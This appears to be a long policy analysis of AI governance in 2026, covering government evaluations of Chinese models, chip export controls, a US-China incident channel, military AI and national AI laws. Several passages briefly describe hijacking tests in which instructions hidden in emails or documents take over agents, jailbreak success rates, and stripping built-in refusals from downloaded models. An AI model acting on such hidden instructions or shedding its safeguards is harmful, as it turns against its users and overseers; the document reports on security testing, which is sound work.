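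| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | Reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks | None |

To combine results from many tests, the centre borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability score, *θ*, and each task a difficulty score, *δ*, and assumes that the chance of success is:

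*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

A model has an even chance of solving a task if its ability score equals the task's difficulty score. The software finds the scores that best fit all the results, then converts the ability scores to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the DeepSeek model 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should have a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time.

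DeepSeek rated V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old, while the centre rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came mainly from the choice of tests. The centre chose its tests before it saw the results and included two sets of questions that were not public, so the model was less likely to have been trained on them. These were good precautions, but the average doesn't show how much the gap varied by subject. DeepSeek's model scored 32 per cent in hacking against GPT-5.5's 71, but nearly matched it in mathematics, where a customer would hardly notice an eight-month lag.

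### Weaknesses in the tests

The cost results depend heavily on which American model is used for comparison. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, based on one American model that performed similarly and was 35 per cent cheaper on average. In 2026, CAISI again found only one suitable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, but DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven tests on which CAISI could compare them.

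Differences in how the centre ran the models matter more for security. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the centre used American models through their companies' services, with the usual protective filters on for the security tests, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers. A Chinese company's own service might have blocked more requests, as the centre acknowledges, so the results do not show that Chinese companies protect their customers worse than American companies do. The method is realistic for someone who downloads the model, and may even understate the danger, because that person could also remove the model's built-in refusals.

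For the hacking tests, the companies gave the centre versions of their American models that the public cannot use, with the outer filters switched off so that it could measure the models' full ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions as further limits that Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based on one set of 41 tasks and that "The Last Ones" has no defenders trying to stop the attack. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, so it could probably attack a small, badly protected network by itself.

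The censorship test checks only for Chinese Communist Party talking points, so it could not show whether an American model repeated the US government's. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. The test is still useful because few other government tests check for this kind of political filtering, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute wants democracies to look for.

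### Safety, security or trade policy?

The evaluations cover safety, security and commercial competition. Checking whether a model answers dangerous biological questions fits both a safety and a security framing. Hijacking tests, in which attackers hide instructions in an email or document to take control of a software agent, are security tests. Downloads, prices and a developer's market value have little to do with either framing, but they matter to an official who wants to know whether China is winning customers.

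Lutnick presented the first DeepSeek report as a trade argument. He said it was clear "that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His interpretation goes further than the results, because a model that attackers can easily hijack is dangerous wherever it comes from, and the tests included no European or other foreign models that might have done well.

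But the centre has also published results that help Chinese companies. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro offered good value and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release. It also judged GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other open-weight models. A body that existed only to promote American products would have had little reason to report this. The evaluations are best described as competent security tests of models chosen for geopolitical reasons. They do not restrict trade, but officials could use them to justify measures that do.

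The British institute instead grouped models by whether their weights were open, and found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had shrunk in 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The American centre emphasised how far Chinese models lag behind. Both findings can be true of the same models. People worried about the race with China can take reassurance from the American finding, but the narrower gap between open and closed models is a reason for concern for everyone who runs a computer network.

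### The international network loses "safety" too

In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Governments had agreed in Seoul to create the network. According to Rachovitsa, the British and American governments proposed renaming it after they had renamed their own institutes, but the other members refused. The director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

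The members later gave up at least the word "safety", and NIST now calls the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The name doesn't include "security" either, so it looks like a compromise that lets members with different priorities work on the same tests.

American participation may matter more than the name. The United States did not join the network's second and third joint tests, while Britain helped lead both. The two countries had adopted similar security vocabulary, so a security framing does not by itself make a government withdraw from cooperation. The joint test of Kimi K3 also shows that the United States still works with Britain when the model being tested is Chinese. Even full American participation would have put little pressure on China, which is not a member of the network.

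### Does security lower the standard for military AI?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, argue that governments are accepting military AI that would fail ordinary safety engineering standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) begins with nuclear power, where American engineers worked to explicit limits on risk even during the arms race with the Soviet Union. The engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept.

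Safety engineers then have to show that a particular system, used for a particular purpose, stays within the limit. One common scale sets four levels of reliability for a protective function. At the strictest level, the function may fail at most 0.01 per cent of the times it is needed, and at the loosest, up to 10 per cent. The American models in the DeepSeek evaluation answered 8 per cent of malicious requests after a jailbreak. If each answer counted as a failure, the models' safeguards would only just reach the loosest level. The comparison is rough because the scale was not designed for deliberate attacks, but it shows roughly how far AI safeguards are from the standards of a nuclear plant.

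Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that the companies borrow engineering terms such as "safety case" and attach them to general tests of what a model can do. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a specific aircraft against specific requirements. A model's score on hacking puzzles cannot show whether it will choose military targets correctly. They name Britain's AI Security Institute among the bodies that take the general approach. They also argue that people use the supposed race against China to justify lower standards, which could leave American forces with unreliable systems that an enemy can exploit.

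When Britain renamed the institute, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that it might examine the risks of military AI. She warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead to systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators to be independent of the industry.

Khlaaf and Myers West are most convincing about what general tests cannot prove. They explain less well what the renaming changed, because the institutes relied on the same general tests when they were called safety institutes. They also blame the AI safety movement for the loose vocabulary, so restoring the old names would not satisfy them. They do not compare the failure rates of military systems before and after the change, so their argument shows how a lower standard could be accepted but not how often it has been.

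The main defence of the turn to security is practical. Some people told ABC News that moving the American centre closer to the White House could give it more prominence and perhaps more funding. A testing body with no regulatory powers also depends on companies for access to their models, and they may cooperate more readily on weapons and hacking than on bias. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support.

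The record so far only weakly supports this reply. The American centre adopted a security mission in 2025 and still has $10 million a year. Britain's institute has more money, but it was already well funded as a safety institute. Companies give both bodies unusual access, such as models with their filters switched off, but the institutes, under their old names, had already tested a model before its release. The security framing may have protected this access from a hostile administration, which would be a real benefit, but there is no way to check this without knowing what would have happened to a body still called the AI Safety Institute.

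### The Iran war and a government's own conduct

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a hard test for a security framing focused on foreign threats. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

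The role of AI in the strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

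If the reports about outdated intelligence are right, a security tester who checked whether Iran could break into Maven or feed it false data could find no weakness, because nobody had attacked it. An engineer of the kind Khlaaf and Myers West have in mind would treat old information as a hazard from the start, and would ask how often it puts a school on a target list and whether the people approving strikes have time to notice.

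The American centre assesses what American and adversary models can do, and looks for foreign influence and hidden behaviour in adversaries' models. It coordinates with the Defense Department on evaluation methods, but its published tasks do not include checking how American forces use AI. The British institute's work with the defence laboratory is about models' scientific abilities, not their use in choosing targets.

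Keeping the old names would probably not have closed this gap. The first institutes had no regulatory powers and tested general models, and the summits that launched them left military AI to other forums. Outside scrutiny is also difficult, because companies keep their models secret and armed forces classify how they use them. In the United States, scrutiny falls mainly to Congress, the courts, the press and the Pentagon's own investigators, who had not released their findings on Minab by 26 November.

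## Measures aimed at rival states: export controls, allied pacts and a US-China channel

Export controls, unlike summit declarations, can affect governments that never agreed to them. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. It also blacklists companies and presses its allies to match its rules. In September 2026, it agreed to open a direct channel to Beijing for AI incidents. Officials designed most of these measures to protect an American lead or to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, so any effect on how police in Xinjiang or Moscow use AI would mostly be incidental.

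### How the chip controls work

Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips linked together. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best chips, and foreign factories need American technology to make them. The US government uses this dependence to apply its export rules abroad, so a company in Malaysia may need an American licence to resell a chip to a Chinese customer.

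The main export controls date from 7 October 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The bureau, the Commerce Department office that issues the licences, has changed the rules repeatedly, often to close gaps that buyers had found.

| Date | Change | Gap or exception that remained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Nvidia sold slightly weaker chips that fell outside the limits |
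| Late 2023 | Stricter limits, and licences for Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Chinese companies could rent chips abroad |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing, and a control on the weights of some advanced closed models | The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 | China could apply to buy chips that Washington had previously presumed it would refuse |
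| May 2026 | A reminder that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still need licences | Data centres could keep using chips they already had |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Smaller rentals remain possible |

The bureau's January 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was the most ambitious of these because it covered models as well as chips. The January 2026 change loosened the controls. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions for selling H200-class chips to China, which include certifying that American buyers have enough supply, having a third party in the United States test the chips, and checking who the customer is.

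China has made little use of this opening. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that there had been a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was trying to build its own chip industry but was probably many years behind. American licences will matter less if China succeeds.

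The November 2026 rule deals with rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there, and applies in the same way to other countries under an American arms embargo. Computing power is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them:

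12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A small customer can stay below this limit, but a company training a frontier model could not. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing 2,000 chips among three buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for someone else and later takes on a large Chinese customer. Centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies.

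The same rule tightens American chip controls by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. It also formally repeals most of the January 2025 rule, and loosens controls on AI models by removing that rule's special category for model weights.

### How chips still reach Chinese companies

Chinese companies have found several ways round the controls. Some reportedly took suitcases full of storage drives abroad and trained models on rented servers. Others bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out that the licence requirement for subsidiaries dates from 2023 and had never lapsed. But the subsidiaries' position was unclear for about a year after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the later worldwide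 rule. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* reports a claim that the subsidiaries acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. If this is even roughly right, the controls were much weaker in practice than on paper.

The May 2026 guidance restricted new purchases but did not affect chips already in use, as The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* notes. Like most chip controls, the guidance can slow the growth of a rival's supply but cannot easily take back chips the rival already has.

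The case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, shows how long enforcement can take. Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Singapore has investigated whether someone falsely declared the destination of servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating whether the servers went on to another country. The American criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

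Diplomacy can also delay enforcement. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The department issued the remote-access rule the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributed the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the bureau normally writes such rules itself.

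None of these disputes was about repression. The November rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). But a Chinese police bureau needs only a few servers to run an existing open-weight model, and Xinjiang's rule-based policing platform needs even less computing power.

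### What the three-month gap can show

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimates from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A three-month gap after four years of chip controls might suggest that the controls have failed.

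The gap alone cannot show whether the controls work, because nobody knows how large it would be without them. Chinese companies might have caught up or moved ahead. They have also had help beyond their own chips, such as rented American ones. The United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A company that trains its model on answers from a rival's model can narrow the gap without matching the rival's computing power.

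The figure also compares different kinds of company. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the leaders, although Amazon has no trouble buying American chips. The gap therefore depends on skill and release decisions as well as chip supply. A comparison of public models also leaves out the stronger models that American companies have not released. The gap varies by subject too, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found one about twice as long in hacking ability.

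Measuring the gap in months creates a further problem. Suppose the effective computing power behind the best models, including the benefits of better software, grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a rival has only 1/*r* as much. If both use it equally well, the rival's lag in years is:

*lag* = log *r* / log *g*

If effective computing power grows tenfold each year, a rival with half as much as the leader is about 3.6 months behind. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold, a rival with half as much is less than two months behind. A shorter lag could therefore mean that rivals are getting around export controls, or only that the whole field is moving faster. These growth rates are illustrative, but the ambiguity doesn't depend on them.

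Chip controls can still limit how widely China uses its models. Benchmarks compare one copy of each model, while chip supply determines how many copies a country can run at once, how many customers it can serve and how many experiments its researchers can try. A country with models three months behind a rival's but a tenth of the computing power would be at a serious disadvantage in work that required millions of software agents.

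The same limit could affect some kinds of repression. Reading every private message in a large country with a large language model would take a lot of computing power, so scarce chips might force the authorities to be selective. But they could use a small model or a list of keywords for most messages and save the large model for the suspicious ones. They could also give the police priority over commercial customers for chips. The controls probably put more pressure on Chinese AI companies than on the Ministry of Public Security.

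### Zhipu's safety pledge and its blacklisting

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to make the safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added it and several subsidiaries to the Entity List, whose members cannot receive goods, software or technology covered by American export rules without a licence. The department accused Zhipu of helping to modernise China's armed forces through its AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

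The two events are compatible because the Seoul commitments did not require companies to turn away military customers. Zhipu was a useful partner from a safety perspective because it had accepted the same commitments as its American competitors, but from a security perspective it was a supplier to an adversary.

Blacklisting did not stop Zhipu from building strong models. Eighteen months later, the American testing centre judged that its GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at the time of its release. Zhipu might still have progressed faster without the restrictions.

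The case also shows how the two approaches can interfere with each other. Keeping a safety promise did not protect Zhipu from the blacklist, and other Chinese companies could see that. Washington could reward safety work by easing restrictions on companies that do it well, but this would mean relaxing a measure against military suppliers for an unrelated reason. Blacklisting also complicates technical help. Foreign researchers can generally publish a flaw they find in Zhipu's model, but they might need a licence to give the company unpublished technical details.

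### Controls on surveillance equipment

The United States has also used the Entity List directly against repression. In October 2019, it blacklisted 28 Chinese organisations over abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The organisations included Xinjiang's public security bureau, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, and iFlytek, which built the system that advises Shanghai's prosecutors on arrest and bail.

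The listing named the abuse and those involved, which no AI summit declaration has done. It did not stop the systems, and iFlytek's platform remained in use in Shanghai. The Entity List restricts iFlytek's purchases from American suppliers but does not prevent Chinese prosecutors from buying its products. The listing probably raised costs and made some foreign companies wary of selling to those named, but China could still get cameras and software from domestic makers.

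Sales to other countries are even harder to control. A government in Africa or Central Asia generally does not need US permission to buy a Chinese camera. The United States has refused to approve new Hikvision and Dahua products for its own market, but this protects American networks more than it protects protesters abroad.

European rules focus on Europe's own exports. Under a 2021 EU regulation, a company must obtain authorisation to export unlisted cyber-surveillance products if the authorities warn it that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the company discovers that a buyer plans to do so, it must tell the authorities. Because the rule covers the buyer's intended use as well as the product, it addresses repression better than a limit on chip speed does. Its weakness is that a police force can describe almost any camera network as a defence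 against crime, and exporters have a commercial incentive to accept that description.

Democracies have also tried to coordinate these rules. At the Summit for Democracy in March 2023, more than twenty governments endorsed a voluntary code on using export controls to prevent human rights abuses. China had not been invited, which may have made it easier to mention repression. However, the leaders at the Seoul AI summit also met without China, and they did not mention surveillance. The code left each government to apply its own laws, so it did not solve uneven enforcement.

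### Allied pacts and trusted partners

American chip controls depend on a few allies. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments tightened export rules in 2023 after pressure from Washington. Tang reports that some American senators want to compel both countries to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. These allies lose sales when they restrict exports, so their support depends partly on what Washington offers or threatens.

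Older arrangements for coordinating export controls have the same weakness as a large summit. The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members added some internet-surveillance systems to its lists in 2013. But they decide by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls aimed at itself. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States and several allies have increasingly introduced matching national controls without waiting for every member to agree.

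A rival can also retaliate. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need, in response to American tariffs, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Supply-chain agreements, such as the accord nine governments concluded in November 2026, can weaken this threat by giving members other sources of materials and parts. A government that can replace Chinese supplies can more easily join a control that China dislikes. But such a pact does not by itself limit what its members or China do with AI.

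Access to models could be another source of influence. In June 2026, the G7 countries debated "trusted partner" access to American models. Under such an arrangement, Washington would offer its best models to selected governments or organisations and could withdraw them if a partner misused them or passed them to an adversary, a penalty that summit declarations lack.

The value of that access depends on the alternatives. A government that can download a Chinese model three months behind the best public ones loses less from exclusion than it would have when the gap was wider. The gap might still matter for cyber defence, where it is longer and a few months can determine whether defenders or attackers find a weakness first.

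Much would also depend on what "trusted" meant. The US government might trust an allied monarchy to keep a model away from China even if the monarchy used it to watch its own critics. The arrangement would restrain repression only if it set conditions on domestic use and someone checked that partners met them. Those conditions would also have to apply to police in democracies, and some partners would probably refuse.

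### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical descriptions of the agreement. However, the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November", while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the American term. But *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by China's state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

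The US-China channel could be useful if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other and officials had to decide quickly whether someone had ordered it. A prompt warning might prevent retaliation. But the two governments have not publicly said which incidents would warrant a warning. As of 17 November, they had also not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

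On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session that month. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, and the results he and Trump described afterwards were agreements between the leaders. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

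The military promise is hard to interpret. Bessent first applied it to "any military decisions" and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow AI to choose individual targets once a person had approved the operation. Even the first version might change little, since humans also approved the Lavender system's targets in Gaza, reportedly after only a brief check. In 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower but clearer commitment that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

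The meeting provides weak evidence that cooperation can survive rivalry. Trump and Xi went ahead with it on the day the new restrictions on remote access to chips took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm encounter despite the dispute over chips, and Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement. The evidence is weak because this was a single meeting, both leaders also wanted to preserve a trade truce, and no crisis has yet tested the channel.

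The US-China channel deals with accidents and misunderstandings, and its published terms don't cover repression. If Chinese police used a model to identify Uyghurs who had criticised the government, Beijing would not consider it an incident to report. The channel would also be of little use against an influence operation or a cyberattack that one government had ordered. Both sides may find the channel acceptable partly because its scope is so narrow.

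### What made arms control work

The United States and the Soviet Union reached their main arms-control agreements while each regarded the other's political system as a threat. They did not need to share values. A government has reason to keep an agreement if the expected cost of breaking it is greater than the benefit:

*p* × *L* > *g*

Here *p* is the chance that others will detect a violation, *L* is what the government would lose if they did, and *g* is what it would gain by cheating. Verification raises *p*. Mutual interest lowers *g*, because a government gains less by breaking a rule that also protects it. Shared values help only if they change one of these quantities.

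The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows how negotiators can design an agreement around what they can verify. Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, so they kept testing underground and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had strong moral support but no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which Russia's president admitted twenty years later. By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases and factories. While the inspections continued, neither government had to rely on the other's good faith. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the treaty by 1991. The United States withdrew in 2019 after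 accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

Some AI agreements could meet these conditions. Large data centres are hard to hide, partly because they use so much electricity, so governments could plausibly verify a limit on very large training runs. Both governments also have an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. A rule about software is harder to verify, because an inspector who sees a server cannot tell whether it is being used to plan deliveries or search for dissidents.

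An incident channel involves less verification and therefore more trust. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after messages between them had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. Such a channel also depends on both sides being willing to talk, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Reporting an AI incident may also expose a flaw that the other side could exploit. Unreported incidents might be hard to detect from abroad. Radiation from the Chernobyl accident was detected in Sweden before Moscow disclosed it, but a model that briefly escaped its operators' control might leave no such trace.

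Repression meets neither condition. A ruler who uses AI to stay in power may gain a great deal from it, and the victims are citizens whose suffering does not directly threaten other governments. Outsiders can sometimes prove the abuse, as they have in Xinjiang, but proof has little effect if the response is mild. Export controls could discourage repression if governments tied them to the abuse, as the United States did in 2019. A chip rule that depends on the state of the AI race cannot do this, because a government that stopped the abuse would still face the same restrictions.

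Human rights did become part of one Cold War bargain between rivals. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was not legally binding, the Soviet Union and 34 other countries promised to respect freedom of thought and conscience. The Soviet government accepted this because it wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders. The following year, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to record violations. The authorities imprisoned or exiled many of them, and the group disbanded in 1982, but Western governments kept raising such cases at the follow-up meetings.

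Historians disagree about how much the Helsinki Accords contributed to the later opening of the Soviet Union. The accords did give dissidents a text that their own government had signed to get something it wanted, and they led to regular meetings where other countries could ask about compliance. China has signed AI summit texts that mention human rights, but those texts don't name any abusive uses of AI, and no AI summit has reviewed how the signers treat their citizens.

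## National policies: how governments weigh risk reduction against innovation

Governments have more control over AI companies and police forces at home than over other participants at a summit. Since 2025, the United States, Britain, the EU and India have all given growth more weight, though each also has some new restrictions. China has kept strict control of content while helping its companies develop AI.

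| | Main rule | Usual justification | Main exemptions | Looser since 2025 | Tighter since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal law; frontier-model laws in three states | Beating China, and lately cyber defence | National-security systems; smaller developers under the state laws | End of Biden's order; federal pressure on state laws | The state laws; voluntary federal review of new models |
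| Britain | No general AI law; existing regulators apply existing laws | Growth and national security | National-security uses, under data-protection law | Limits on automated decisions | Offence of making sexual deepfakes |
| EU | AI Act | Safety and fundamental rights, and lately competitiveness | Military, defence and national-security uses | Delay of high-risk duties; end of a liability proposal | First bans; duties for general-purpose models |
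| China | Filing, security assessment, content control and labelling | Stability, development and self-reliance | Research and internal use | No major change; the main easing came in 2023 | Compulsory labels |
| India | Voluntary guidelines and existing laws | Growth and inclusion | Agencies that the government exempts from data-protection law | Little to loosen | Compulsory labels and faster removal of illegal content |

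### Washington's voluntary approach

After President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, his administration also turned against state regulation. In December 2025 he ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and raised the possibility of withholding some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury notes.

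One model then made the White House more cautious. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would let companies release such models only after they had been "proven safe". Trump planned to sign a draft order on 21 May but decided against it because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the new version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

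The final order lets companies refuse a review and rules out using it to create a licensing system. It assigns the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, to decide which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that companies that decline may still face informal pressure to join.

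The security framing had mixed effects. An administration that had opposed safety rules accepted testing before release once officials saw cyberattacks as the danger. But the order's tests cover only hacking, so a model could pass them and still help a government track its critics.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

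*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws. An earlier House draft, from a Republican and a Democrat, would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A single national standard could therefore be stricter or weaker than the state laws it replaced.

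### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. All three require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

| State | Signed | In force | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 2025 | January 2026 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one |
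| New York | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Illinois | July 2026 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 | Compulsory every year |

New York's amendment brought its law into line with California's, according to the privacy association IAPP. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois went further by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) gives the later start date for audits, so there will be no evidence about how well they work until at least 2028.

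These laws passed partly because they require less than earlier proposals. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments, and found that the American proposals that became law were those closest to what companies already did. The laws probably put more pressure on a careless newcomer than on a company that already publishes a safety plan.

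Current American state bills set high thresholds for a catastrophe, such as 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The EU's rules for the most capable models also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A developer whose model helped police identify peaceful protesters would have a risk to assess under the European approach but probably nothing to report in California.

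### Britain's missing bill and Europe's delay

In July 2024 the British government promised a law to regulate developers of the most powerful AI models. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the government was still delaying a year later, and there is no sign that Parliament has passed such a law since. Ministers have instead concentrated on the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which aims to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and make it easier to build data centres. The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, relaxed limits on decisions that software makes without human involvement. The act also made it an offence to create a sexual image of an adult without their consent, including with AI.

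The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much broader. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, police, border guards and courts use. The first bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed that August. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. The amendment also banned apps that produce fake nude images of real people.

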